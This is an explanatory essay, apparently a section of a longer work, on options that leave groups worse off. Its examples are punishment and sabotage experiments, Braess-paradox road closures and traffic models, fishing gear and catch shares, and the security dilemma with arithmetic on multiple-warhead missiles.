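Experiments on public goods have tested an option that a selfish player should never use, whereas the added option in the Braess network is dominant. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) put people in groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. If all four keep their tokens, each ends with 20, and if all contribute everything, each ends with 32. Keeping is dominant because a contributor gets back only 0.4 of each token.

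In some rounds, players could also pay to reduce the income of others in their group after seeing what each had contributed. They used this option to punish low contributors, and contributions rose when they would otherwise have fallen towards zero. If all players were selfish, the option should have changed nothing. They would not punish in the last round, because punishing costs money and brings nothing back, and since they would expect this, they would ignore the threat in earlier rounds too. Average earnings were lower with punishment than without it in the early rounds, but higher by the end, after most players had begun to contribute and there was less to punish.

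Whether the option to punish leaves players better off depends on how often they use it. In the version most often used since, a player spends 1 token to take 3 from another, so the two lose 4 in total. If everyone contributes one more token, each earns 0.6 more. If players spend an average of one token each on punishment per round, they lose as much as they would gain by each contributing almost 7 more tokens.

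Groups can take a long time to recover that cost. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008), in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, compared games of 10 rounds with games of 50. Compared with groups that could not punish, groups that could earned less in the short games but more in the long ones, because the threat alone eventually kept contributions high. Many early experiments lasted about ten rounds, so they may have made punishment look worse than it would be in a long-lasting group.

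In *Winners Don't Punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) added a third option to a repeated two-player prisoner's dilemma. A player could punish the other by paying 1 to reduce the other's payoff by 4. People cooperated more when they had this option, but their average payoff did not rise, and those who earned the most rarely punished.

Results also vary from place to place. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same public-goods game in 16 cities. When players could punish each other, those in Boston contributed an average of about 18 of their 20 tokens, while those in Athens contributed fewer than 6. In Athens, Muscat and several other cities, many players punished people who had contributed more than they had, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. The rules and payoffs were the same everywhere, so knowing them is not always enough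 to predict whether an added option will help.

In *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let players retaliate against whoever had punished them. About a quarter of punishments drew retaliation, and fear of it made cooperators less willing to punish free riders. Cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that had no way to punish. This is the clearest case outside traffic of extra options lowering a group's earnings, although a lower group total doesn't prove that every member lost.

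### An option to sabotage

In a tournament, the best performer wins a prize, so a contestant can get ahead by working harder or by spoiling a rival's work. Suppose two equally able workers compete for a bonus of 60. Each unit of sabotage raises the saboteur's chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 0.6, and s units cost the saboteur s²/50. Whatever the other does, each worker does best with 15 units, which cost 4.5. The sabotage cancels out, so each still has an even chance of the bonus. Both are 4.5 worse off than if sabotage had been impossible, and their employer loses some of their output.

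Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011) studied such contests in *Sabotage in Tournaments*. Some participants acted as employers, who set the prizes, and others acted as workers. As the theory predicts, both effort and sabotage rose with the gap between the winner's and the loser's pay. Employers chose tournament pay more often when the experimenters made sabotage impossible, which suggests that they expected sabotage to cost them money.

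How much workers sabotaged each other depended on more than what they stood to gain. They did it less when wages were higher overall, and less when the instructions called it "sabotage" rather than something neutral. Letting employers and workers talk also reduced sabotage when they agreed on more equal prizes and higher output. With equal prizes, a worker gains nothing by spoiling a rival's work, so the option can remain available and do little harm.

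## What road closures and other networks show

Faster traffic after a road closure shows a Braess effect only if the same people make the same car trips at the same times, take different routes, and all arrive sooner. Checking this requires travel times for whole trips, because you can't tell from a count of cars on nearby streets whether the missing drivers took another route or stayed at home. The usual accounts of the three most famous closures don't include these travel times.

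### Stuttgart, 42nd Street and Seoul

Writers usually trace the Stuttgart story to three pages of a 1969 book on graph theory by Walter Knödel, but their retellings disagree. According to an unsigned web page from the Virtual Center for Supernetworks at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, a new road made traffic worse, and traffic improved only after the city tore the road up. George Szpiro writes that the city's road-building merely failed to help, and that traffic improved once the city closed one section. Neither version gives travel times or traffic counts.

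Szpiro also claims that Stuttgart prompted Braess's research, but this is doubtful. Braess's original article, *Über ein Paradoxon aus der Verkehrsplanung* (1968), reached the journal in March 1968, and some accounts date the road-building to 1969. In slides for a 2006 lecture, Braess recalled that Knödel had given a talk in Münster and that he himself had wanted to study Knödel's algorithm. Knödel may therefore have had the theory in mind when he described Stuttgart.

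New York closed 42nd Street, a busy crosstown road, for Earth Day on 22 April 1990. The *New York Times* published Gina Kolata's article about it eight months later. Heidelberg University's summary of the article reports that people expected a horrible day for motorists, but traffic "seemed to flow better than before". Later accounts are less tentative. Science Norway's *Closing a road can reduce traffic* reports that traffic flowed better than usual, and *Exploring Braess’ paradox in pedestrian evacuation traffic* (2025) cites the closure as an empirical observation.

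The closure lasted one day, a Sunday, when most office workers were not commuting. Predictions of gridlock may have kept other drivers away, though the festivities may also have drawn some in. *The Use of Braess's Paradox for Urban Planning* (Xia, 2020), a master's thesis on Seattle, recommends the closure as an example of testing a different network "under the same demand", but demand probably differed that day. Even a modest drop in traffic could explain the improvement. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Youn, Jeong and Gastner, 2007) uses a formula in which congestion delay rises with the tenth power of traffic. By that formula, 10% fewer cars would cut the delay by about 65%.

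Seoul removed a road permanently. The mathematics magazine Plus reports that work to remove a six-lane highway and restore the Cheonggyecheon stream began in 2003 and the project opened in 2005. Scientific American's *Removing Roads and Traffic Lights Speeds Urban Travel* (2009) reports that transport professionals were surprised when the city's traffic flow improved.

According to a case brief cited in *Braess’s Paradox*, an unsigned page on Velobot Wiki, the corridor had carried roughly 169,000 vehicles a day, and after the redesign bus use rose by 15.1% and subway use by 3.3%. The page lists bus upgrades and street redesign among the accompanying changes. If these second-hand figures are roughly right, some former drivers probably switched to public transport.

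Xia cites Easley and Kleinberg for the contrary claim that travel times in Seoul improved although traffic flow stayed about the same. Rerouting would produce that result, but so would a loss of some car trips that growth elsewhere in the city happened to offset. A citywide total isn't enough to tell which happened.

New York closed Broadway to cars at Times Square in 2009. Edelman's *New study finds that road closures can alleviate congestion* presents the lower congestion nearby as another example of the paradox. But traffic near a closed street can improve while drivers on other streets lose time, so a local improvement isn't enough to show that the paradox occurred.

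### Cancelled trips, fuller buses and new traffic

Traffic may also speed up after a closure because some people stop driving. Planners call this traffic evaporation, and Viewpoint Vancouver (2017) includes the claim that a high proportion of traffic "just disappears" when a city removes road capacity. After a fire destroyed a bridge in Rouen in 2012, drivers used the other bridges more over the next two years, but fewer cars crossed in total. The closure was unplanned, so the drop can't be due to a bus scheme designed to accompany it.

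In 1998, Cairns, Hass-Klau and Goodwin collected more than 70 cases of road closures and traffic restrictions. Xia counts them as real-world examples of the Braess paradox because congestion eventually fell. Congestion could also have fallen through traffic evaporation, where some car trips disappear. Drivers' travel times don't include the loss to people who gave up trips they wanted to make.

Drivers who switch to public transport can make everyone's trip faster. This is the Downs–Thomson paradox, named after Anthony Downs and John Michael Thomson. People switch between car and public transport until the two take equally long, so the speed of public transport determines the speed of driving.

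Suppose 10,000 commuters choose between driving and a bus that has its own lane. If c of them drive, a car trip takes 20 + c/240 minutes. The bus company runs fewer buses when it has fewer riders, so a bus trip takes 35 + c/400 minutes. The times match when 9,000 people drive, and everyone travels for 57.5 minutes. If the city narrows the road so that a car trip takes 20 + c/200 minutes, the times match when 6,000 people drive, and everyone travels for 50 minutes.

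Widening the road again would add 7.5 minutes to every trip. Like the Braess shortcut, the extra capacity harms everyone, but mainly because each person who leaves the bus makes the service worse for the remaining riders. If this happened in Seoul, the old highway may have been harmful even though the Braess paradox was not the cause.

Induced demand is the reverse of evaporation. A new road makes driving easier, so people drive more and use up some or all of the time saved. A transport modeller at the consultancy Veitch Lister objects when people explain this by the Braess paradox. Braess assumed a fixed set of trips and changed only their routes, whereas induced traffic comes from people who travel at busier times, give up public transport, or choose more distant destinations. These people presumably gain something from the change, so a new road that fills up with traffic has not necessarily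 left everyone worse off.

The modeller also finds Braess's figures contrived, because each extra car causes ten times as much delay on the narrow links as on the wide ones. A factor of 2 or 3 would be more realistic. A smaller factor reduces the maximum delay the new road adds, but the paradox still occurs. If the delay per unit of traffic on the narrow links falls from 10 to 2 and nothing else changes, the new road lengthens trips when traffic is between about 11.4 and 80 units, a wider range than the original 2.58 to 8.89. It adds at most 6.7 units of time to a 70-unit trip, compared with 16.4 in Braess's version.

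Cities could distinguish rerouting from evaporation by comparing a closure's effects in quiet and busy hours. In the four-node Braess network, closing the shortcut would lengthen trips in light traffic, shorten them in heavier traffic, and make no difference in the heaviest. If people were cancelling trips instead, closures should help most at the busiest times, when each missing car saves the others the most time. A city could close one street in randomly chosen weeks and record travel times between fixed pairs of places throughout the day. Short, unpredictable closures would also give people less reason to switch to the bus.

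### Closing streets in a model

Computer models can hold the trips fixed, which can't be done in a real city. Youn and colleagues mapped the main roads of three cities and estimated each segment's delay from its length, number of lanes and traffic. For each city, they computed the equilibrium for traffic between one starting point and one destination, then closed the segments one at a time in the model.

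| | Boston | London | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | Harvard Square to Boston Common | Borough to Farringdon | Washington Market Park to Queens Midtown Tunnel |
| Links in the network | 246 | 217 | 319 |
| Highest price of anarchy | 1.30 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Vehicles per hour in closure test | 10,000 | 10,000 | 18,000 |
| Links whose closure cut travel time | 6 | 7 | 12 |

Between 2% and 4% of the links made traffic worse. Youn and colleagues present this as an improvement on the "sketchy empirical evidence" from earlier work, including Knödel's and Kolata's. Their simulations use real street maps but unrealistic traffic, since every car in a city makes the same trip. Youn and colleagues caution that different start and end points could change the number and location of the harmful links.

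Retellings have obscured this limitation. For example, Plus magazine reports that planners have called for closing parts of the road that connects Borough and Farringdon stations in London. The claim probably comes from this model, in which the stations are only the start and end of the simulated trip.

The price of anarchy also limits what closures can achieve, because closing roads can't bring total travel time below the best a planner could do with every road open. At Boston's highest ratio of 1.30, closures could save at most 23%. For Singapore, *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) reports an upper bound on the ratio, estimated at 1.11 to 1.22, so closures there could save at most 10% to 18%. Closures would save nothing when the ratio is 1. In the three cities that Youn and colleagues studied, the ratio is 1 in light traffic and returns to 1 as traffic becomes heavy, according to *The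 Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019).

More realistic models need to include many different trips. In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016) used traffic data to estimate where drivers in eastern Massachusetts started and ended their trips. Xia's model of downtown Seattle used a regional planning agency's estimates of trips between 148 zones. In the model, Xia closed each of 917 links in turn and identified 44 as problematic.

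The Seattle figure doesn't show how common harmful links are. A link qualified if it was among the 5% whose closure reduced the travel-time index most, and 5% of 917 is about 46. The index adds up the time needed to cross every link once, so an empty street counts as much as a crowded one, and a lower total doesn't mean that drivers arrive sooner. The largest reduction was 1.8 minutes out of 173, or about 1%. Xia acknowledges that the model ignores one-way streets and that leaving out Interstate 5 may have distorted the results near its ramps.

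Edelman describes a study, reported in 2019, that simulated combinations of street closures in downtown Winnipeg and found some that reduced total vehicle travel time in the area. Xia, Sun and colleagues (2015) found that most streets in San Francisco hardly affect the network's efficiency, but that closing a few would reduce travel costs considerably. Both findings are model predictions, which the researchers did not test by closing the streets.

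In Norway, by contrast, researchers at the Institute of Transport Economics told Science Norway that the paradox has almost never appeared in their simulations of new roads. The exception was in the early 1990s, when they simulated an extra lane on Oslo's E18 motorway beyond two planned tunnels and found that drivers would take longer to reach their destinations. The institute has not actively looked for the paradox, and Science Norway suggests it might have found more examples if it had. Planners also tend to propose roads they expect to help, so both findings could be right.

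Standard models may miss some cases because they treat delay on each road separately. A real queue can grow backwards through a junction and block drivers who were not headed for the road where it began. Van Arem, of Delft University of Technology, argues that in models with queues, added links can lengthen trips even in very small networks, and that this is common in real networks.

### Navigation apps

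A navigation app can have the same effect as a new road by directing through traffic onto side streets that few outsiders knew about. The Heidelberg article argues that Google Maps combines data from many drivers but looks for the best route for each user, without coordinating routes to reduce everyone's travel time. Such apps make the assumption of selfish routing more realistic because drivers know more about current delays. But the argument is based on how the app chooses routes and includes no before-and-after travel times from streets that apps opened to through traffic.

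Traffic on side streets can also slow down without any Braess effect. In his 2006 slides, Braess describes an old German town with a narrow road through the centre and a longer bypass. Suppose 10,000 through drivers all take the bypass, which takes 30 minutes, while residents cross the town in 10. Every 50 through cars on the town road add a minute to the trip. If an app shows this road to the through drivers, 1,000 of them will use it, and it will also take 30 minutes. The through drivers save no time and the residents lose 20 minutes, so the result is Pareto-worse, although most drivers are no worse off.

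Braess's remedy is to forbid through traffic in the town. He thought that improving a congested road could even make the congestion worse, because drivers avoid such a road partly for psychological reasons and an improvement makes them less reluctant to use it. An app that shows the actual travel time might also reduce their reluctance.

A lower speed limit can keep through drivers off a city's main street. In one of the Heidelberg simulations, 3,650 drivers use the main street, and 200 through drivers can either reach it by an access street or take a bypass. Lowering the speed limit on the access street sends the through drivers to the bypass and reduces the average travel time. With only 1,000 drivers on the main street, the through drivers already prefer the bypass, so the lower limit brings no benefit.

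### Springs, wires and fluids

The same effect occurs in physical systems. Suppose a weight hangs from two springs, one above the other, joined by a 10 cm rope. Each spring is 60 cm long when it carries the whole weight, so the weight hangs 130 cm below the ceiling. Two 80 cm ropes hang slack, one from the ceiling to the top of the lower spring and the other from the bottom of the upper spring to the weight. Cutting the short rope pulls the long ropes tight, and each spring then carries half the weight and shrinks to 40 cm. The weight now hangs 40 + 80 = 120 cm below the ceiling, 10 cm higher. The short rope had made each spring carry the full load, much as the Braess shortcut puts every driver on both narrow links.

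Youn and colleagues note that removing wires can also increase an electrical circuit's conductance, and that the laws governing currents are closely related to Wardrop's condition for traffic. In 2012, physicists in France and Belgium demonstrated the effect in low-temperature experiments on a microscopic network, where an extra path for electrons reduced conductance. Computer models suggest new lines could have similar effects in power grids, and researchers have also studied the paradox in gas pipelines and networks of tiny fluid channels. Physical laws produce the harm in these systems and nobody chooses a route, so they provide no evidence about incentives.

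## Better fishing gear, larger fleets and smaller catches

A boat with better fishing gear catches more than its rivals, but if every boat adopts the gear, they may all end up catching less. Each boat's extra catch leaves fewer fish to grow and breed, which reduces what every boat can catch later.

The biologist Milner Schaefer published the standard model of this process in 1954. Suppose a fishing ground can support at most 100,000 tonnes of fish, and a very small stock grows by 40% a year. A stock of S tonnes then grows each year by

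0.4 × S × (1 − S/100,000) tonnes.

The stock grows slowly when few fish are left to breed and when it is close to its limit. It grows fastest at 50,000 tonnes, adding 10,000 tonnes a year.

Now suppose 100 boats each take 0.2% of the stock a year, or 20% in total. The stock settles at 50,000 tonnes, where growth exactly replaces the catch, and each boat lands 100 tonnes. New gear then lets a boat take 0.3%. Once the stock has settled again, one boat's yearly catch is roughly:

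| | No other boat has the gear | Every other boat has it |
|---|---|---|
| **This boat has the gear** | 149 tonnes | 75 tonnes |
| **This boat does not** | 100 tonnes | 50 tonnes |

The four outcomes rank in the same order as those for a driver with or without a permit for the Braess shortcut. If every boat adopts the gear, the boats take 30% of the stock a year, the stock falls to 25,000 tonnes, and each boat lands 75 tonnes. The first boat to adopt the gear gains about 49 tonnes, almost all of it from the other boats' catches, but each of them loses only half a tonne.

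The new gear reduces each boat's catch only if the fleet has more than 80 boats. With n boats, each lands 200 − n tonnes if all use the old gear and 300 − 2.25n if all use the new. In a fleet of 40, the new gear raises each boat's catch from 160 tonnes to 210, while in a fleet of 120 it cuts the catch from 80 to 30. The damage grows with the fleet, and 134 boats with the new gear would eventually catch every fish. The Braess shortcut, by contrast, becomes harmless in very heavy traffic.

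The loss also takes years to appear. If all 100 boats adopt the gear at once, each lands 150 tonnes in the first year, because the stock is still 50,000 tonnes. The annual catch per boat drops below 100 tonnes only in the eighth year, and the cumulative catch stays above what the old gear would have landed until the nineteenth. A skipper close to retirement may therefore gain from the gear, and fishers who judge it by the first few seasons will consider it a success.

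Someone who controlled the whole fleet would welcome the new gear. About 67 boats using it could land the 10,000 tonnes that previously took 100 boats, and the other 33 could stay in port.

### When anyone can join

These calculations hold the number of boats constant. In 1954 the economist H. Scott Gordon analysed open-access fisheries, which anyone may use without limit or charge. He argued that profits attract new boats until the average boat only covers its costs.

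Suppose a boat must land 60 tonnes of fish a year to cover its running costs, and the new gear adds nothing to those costs. Boats then enter or leave the fishery until each lands 60 tonnes a year.

| | Old gear | New gear |
|---|---|---|
| Boats | 140 | 107 |
| Stock (tonnes) | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Total catch (tonnes a year) | 8,400 | 6,400 |
| Profit per boat | 0 | 0 |

Boat owners break even with or without the gear, so in the long run it does not lower their payoffs. It does reduce the fish stock and the total catch, and people who buy fish bear much of the loss. But if running a boat cost more than 120 tonnes of fish, fewer boats would go out, the stock would be larger to begin with, and the gear would increase the total catch.

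Shrinking the fleet from 140 boats to 107 can be difficult because a trawler has few other uses. An owner who has already paid for one may keep fishing as long as the catch covers fuel and wages. If all 140 boats adopted the gear and kept fishing, they would take 42% of the stock a year, more than the stock can replace at any size. Fisheries economists use the term "overcapacity" for a fleet larger than the stock can support.

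### The collapse of Newfoundland cod

Canada closed the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador in July 1992, putting about 30,000 people out of work. Large trawlers, including foreign factory ships that could fish far offshore and freeze the cod on board, had helped push the catch to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, but catches then fell steeply. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 miles in 1977 and excluded most of the foreign boats, but Canadian companies expanded their own trawler fleets.

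The fishery was no longer open to everyone by then. The government set quotas intended to take about a fifth of the stock each year, but scientists had overestimated the stock, and later assessments found that boats had taken more than twice that share. In Schaefer's model, managers who aim for 20% but always believe the stock is twice its real size would take 40%, which is enough to wipe out the stock.

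Trawlers and sonar increased the cod catch and also contributed to scientists' overestimate of how many cod were left. As cod numbers fell, the remaining fish gathered in dense groups that crews could still find. The trawlers' catch rates therefore stayed high, and scientists were using those rates to estimate the stock. Inshore fishers, whose traps stayed in one place, were already complaining of poor catches in the 1980s.

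The water was also unusually cold around 1990. The biologists Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that overfishing, not the cold, caused the collapse. Other researchers give the cold more weight, because it may have slowed the growth of cod and driven them south. The stock also stayed small for decades after the closure, which suggests that fishing was not the only thing limiting it. Canada ended the moratorium in 2024 and set a small quota.

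The collapse is therefore good evidence that modern gear can destroy a stock when quotas are too high. It is weaker evidence that adding the gear made things worse, since we can't tell how the cod would have fared under the same quotas with older boats.

### More fishing power since 1880

British steam trawlers started work in about 1880, quickly depleted the coastal flatfish they targeted and then had to move offshore, according to *The Spatial Expansion and Ecological Footprint of Fisheries (1950 to Present)*. Stocks recovered around the two world wars, and later boats had diesel engines, refrigeration and echo-sounding equipment. The recoveries are evidence that fishing had caused much of the depletion. But they don't show how much better gear contributed, because war kept boats in port.

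*Dynamic patterns of overexploitation in fisheries* describes how British trawlers kept gaining fishing power even as their catch declined. Thurstan, Brockington and Roberts estimated in 2010 that these trawlers landed about one-seventeenth as much fish per unit of fishing power as in the late nineteenth century.

Much of the growth in fishing power is hard to see because the number of boats doesn't change. Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly reviewed more than 50 studies in 2019 and found that equipment such as GPS and fish finders raised a vessel's catching power by an average of 2% a year, the trade publication SeafoodSource reports. At that rate, catching power doubles every 35 years. The researchers told UBC, their university, that fisheries managers usually ignore this "technological creep". In the example with 100 boats, growth of 2% a year would raise the share of the stock that the same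 boats take from 20% to 30% in about 20 years, without anyone making a decision that looked important.

Rousseau, Watson and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Evolution of global marine fishing fleets and the response of fished resources* that the world's fishing fleet grew from 1.7 million vessels in 1950 to 3.7 million in 2015, while its engine power rose from 25 to 145 gigawatts. In most countries, the "effective" catch per unit of fishing effort fell to a fifth of its 1950 value.

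Much of the fall in that last figure comes from an assumption, so it doesn't show that the average boat lands a fifth of what it did. To calculate effective effort, Rousseau and colleagues assumed that technology improved by 2.6% a year. Over 65 years this multiplies fishing power by about 5.3, so the catch per unit of effective effort would fall to about a fifth even if the catch per unit of unadjusted effort had not changed. The adjustment is reasonable for judging how scarce fish have become, because a boat with sonar that lands the same amount as a boat without it must be fishing a thinner stock.

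World catches grew for decades after 1950, as the model predicts for a fleet that is still small. Since the late 1980s they have stayed between 86 and 94 million tonnes a year. *Food security and marine capture fisheries* reports that the world fleet's fishing power rose about sixfold between 1970 and 2005, while its productivity fell by the same factor. These estimates imply that six times the fishing power brought in about the same amount of fish. That is strong evidence of waste, but it does not show that the world catch fell. Fleets also moved to new waters during this period, which can keep the world total steady while local stocks decline.

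The latest assessment by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) classifies 37.6% of 2,665 marine fish stocks as overfished, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). Farming News' *FAO releases the most detailed global assessment of marine fish stocks* (2025) reports that the FAO's review a year earlier found 35.5% of 2,570 stocks overfished. Larger stocks are in better condition, and 72.6% of the fish landed in 2023 came from stocks that the FAO considers sustainably fished. Manuel Barange, who directs the FAO's fisheries division, told Mongabay that the biggest problem is "insufficient management of fisheries".

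The World Bank has estimated how much money fisheries lose each year compared with well-managed ones that have larger stocks and less fishing. Its earlier figure, cited by Anticamara, Watson and colleagues (2011), was $50 billion a year, and its 2017 report *The Sunken Billions Revisited* put the loss at $83 billion for 2012. Like the price of anarchy, these estimates compare the actual outcome with the best possible one, so they don't show whether fishers would be richer if sonar had never been invented.

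### Why banning one kind of gear moves the race

Suppose a government bans the new gear in the example with 100 boats, but a boat can get the same advantage from a bigger engine or from spending 50% more days at sea. Every number in the first table stays the same. The ban removes one way to take a larger share of the stock, but each boat still gains by taking a larger share. The ban may even raise fishers' costs, since the bigger engine or extra days may be more expensive than the gear.

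Fishers in Alaska's Bristol Bay had to catch salmon from sailboats until 1951, when the government allowed engines. A rule still limits their boats to 32 feet, so owners have built wider and more powerful ones. Around Barcelona, owners have scrapped 29 trawlers since the 1990s and built 14 new ones, according to *Bottom-trawling along submarine canyons impacts deep sedimentary regimes*. The fleet's total horsepower fell by about 30%, a smaller drop than in the number of boats, because the average boat's horsepower rose by 50%.

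Shorter seasons cause the same problem. When Alaska's halibut managers closed the fishery earlier to limit the catch, owners used more boats and gear in the remaining days. By the early 1990s, the season in the main areas lasted two or three days a year. Crews went out in bad weather because they could not wait for the next day, and buyers had to freeze most of the catch because it arrived all at once.

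Gear rules can still help when fishers have no close substitute for what the rule forbids, or when the gear does other damage, such as killing young fish. They work less well as the only limit on catches.

### Catch shares

A catch share gives each boat or company a right to a fixed part of a total limit, and holders can often sell or lease it. Suppose each of the 100 boats may land 95 tonnes a year. A boat that buys the new gear can't land more fish, but it can catch its 95 tonnes in two-thirds of the time. The gear now saves fuel and wages, and one boat's purchase no longer reduces what the others may catch.

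Alaska introduced individual quotas for halibut in 1995, and the season lengthened to about eight months. In 2017, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith tested whether this effect is typical. They matched each of 39 US fisheries that had adopted catch shares, such as individual quotas, with a similar fishery that had not, and compared them before and after the change. Seasons became longer under catch shares, which is strong evidence that they slowed the race to fish. However, a longer season doesn't by itself mean that fish stocks have grown.

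In 2008, Costello, Gaines and Lynham studied fishery collapses using catch records from 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below a tenth of its historical maximum. By 2003, the 121 fisheries with tradable catch shares had collapsed about half as often as the rest. Costello and colleagues tried to allow for differences between the two groups, but governments had not assigned shares at random, and countries that use them tend to have better science and enforcement. Catch shares also come with a limit on the total catch, which may account for much of the protection, but they would not have saved the northern cod, because its limit was twice as high as it should have been.

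Quotas also disadvantage later entrants, who have to buy what the first holders often received for free. Crews may throw small fish overboard to fill their quota with more valuable ones, so the recorded catch can understate how many fish they kill.

### Rules that fishers made themselves

Some communities have limited their own fishing without a government quota. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected such cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, licensed fishers drew lots for a list of named fishing spots each September and then moved along the list by one spot a day. Everyone got a turn at the best spots, so nobody gained from having a faster boat to reach them first. Anyone who took another's spot would meet its rightful user there that morning, which made the rule easy to enforce.

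The anthropologist James Acheson found that lobster fishers on Monhegan Island in Maine had agreed on a maximum number of traps per person and a closed season covering about half the year. These limits worked partly because the fishers kept outsiders from setting traps nearby. Neighbours can also count buoys more easily than they can check lobster sales.

Ostrom also described failures. At Mawelle in Sri Lanka, villagers shared the good fishing days fairly by taking turns using large nets from the beach. But owning a net gave a villager a place in the rotation, so villagers kept adding nets until there were far more than the beach could use. The extra nets added little to the total catch, and each owner's share shrank. The rule about turns had moved the competition to the number of nets, much as free entry moves it to the number of boats in Gordon's analysis.

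These cases show that users can sometimes give up a harmful option together. But most involve small groups who live close to one another and can recognise a stranger, so they are a poor guide to fleets whose crews meet only at sea.

### A treaty on subsidies

Governments make overcapacity worse when they pay for fuel or new boats. In the free-entry example with the new gear, suppose a subsidy cuts the cost of running a boat from 60 tonnes of fish to 50. More boats enter, the stock falls from 20,000 tonnes to about 16,700, and the total catch falls from 6,400 tonnes to about 5,600. Owners still make no profit. But when fleets from several countries share a stock, each government has a reason to subsidise its own fleet, because its boats then catch fish that the other fleets would have caught.

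Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have negotiated over these payments since 2001. Their *Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies* took effect in September 2025. According to the think tank IISD, it bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing depleted stocks without efforts to restore them, and for unregulated fishing on the high seas. It has no general ban on subsidies that enlarge fleets, and members are still negotiating over payments for fuel, gear and vessel construction. National Herald's *India backs WTO fisheries pact, retains demand for fairer Phase 2 rules* (2026) reports that India wants developing countries to have 25 years to adjust.

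Those talks are due to resume in 2027. According to Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026), 42 members, which together take almost 20% of the world's sea catch, had not ratified the existing agreement by November 2026. If members can't agree on the remaining subsidies by 15 September 2029, the existing agreement will lapse.

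## Weapons that left rival states less secure

A new weapon can leave two rival states less secure even though each had good reason to build it. To show that this happened, a historian needs to know what each government wanted and expected, but the records usually stay secret for decades. The historian also has to judge how secure each state would have been without the weapon. The nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war, so historians can't compare how many occurred before and after a weapon was built. Most of the evidence is calculations of what each side could have done to the other and records of what officials said in private.

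### The security dilemma

Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. Jervis (1978) gives the best-known analysis in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Householders can put bars on their windows without making their neighbours less safe. But before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and that navy could also seize Germany's trade and colonies.

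One of Jervis's examples is a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built railways, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent "a good deal of money" for nothing. The memorandum favoured building, but Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

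Much like the drivers with permits for the Braess shortcut, states in this position would give up the option only if their rivals had to.

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage, which we can measure partly by cost. Suppose each state can offset a dollar of the other's new forces by spending 50 cents. If one spends an extra $100 million, the other responds with $50 million, the first with $25 million, and so on, for a total of about $200 million. If each response had to be 20% larger than the one before, the spending would never stop.

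Offence also has the advantage when striking first is better than waiting. A state that merely fears a war then has a reason to start one. In 1914, most European leaders believed that the side that attacked first would win quickly. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong, but the belief had already added to the pressure for war.

The other variable is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A fort can't cross a border, while a tank can invade or repel an invasion. When the difference is clear, states can protect themselves without alarming their neighbours and can agree to ban the weapons most useful for attack. In 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Each could then defend its home waters but would have struggled to attack the other's.

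Defensive weapons don't always reassure a rival, though. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that when defence has the advantage, every state has reason to choose defensive weapons, so the choice reveals little about a state's motives.

Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". Neither superpower could protect its cities, so each relied on being able to retaliate. In Jervis's analysis, a missile that can only destroy cities is defensive, because a state would use it only to retaliate. Weapons that shield cities or destroy the other side's missiles are offensive, because they could let a state attack without suffering retaliation.

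### Three warheads on one missile

A MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle) is one of several warheads that a single missile carries and sends to separate targets. Suppose two states each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and a warhead aimed at a silo has an 80% chance of destroying it. If each missile has one warhead, an attacker that fires all 100 destroys about 80 silos, leaving itself with no missiles and the victim with about 20.

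Now suppose each missile carries three warheads. The attacker can put two warheads on every silo by firing 67 missiles. A silo survives both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the victim has about 4 missiles left and the attacker has 33. Striking first now gives the attacker an advantage, at least if we count only missiles.

Each state still has a reason to add warheads. If its rival strikes first in this way, the number of warheads it has left for retaliation is:

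| | Rival's missiles have one warhead | Rival's missiles have three |
|---|---|---|
| **This state's missiles have one warhead** | 20 | 4 |
| **This state's missiles have three** | 60 | 12 |

The numbers rank in the same order as the payoffs in hold and grab, so both states add warheads and each scores 12 instead of 20.

The damage comes from putting many warheads in one place, not from their total number. If each state had put its 300 warheads on 300 missiles in separate silos, an attacker that fired all its missiles would have left its victim with 60. The damage also depends on accuracy. A missile carrying three warheads aimed at different silos destroys 2.4 silos on average when each warhead succeeds with probability 0.8. At a probability of 0.3 it destroys only 0.9, so the attacker uses up more missiles than it destroys.

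The model leaves out submarines, bombers and launch on warning. Submarines at sea are hard to find, and one can carry more than enough warheads for retaliation. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* gives the example of a Russian submarine with 16 missiles and about 100 warheads. Some bombers could take off before the attack arrived. A state could also launch its missiles as soon as it detected an attack, so the incoming warheads would hit empty silos, but then a false alarm could start a war. Given all three, neither superpower could have counted on escaping retaliation. MIRVs still made silos more tempting targets and gave leaders less time to think in a crisis, but this loss of security is smaller than the table suggests.

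### How the United States came to deploy MIRVs

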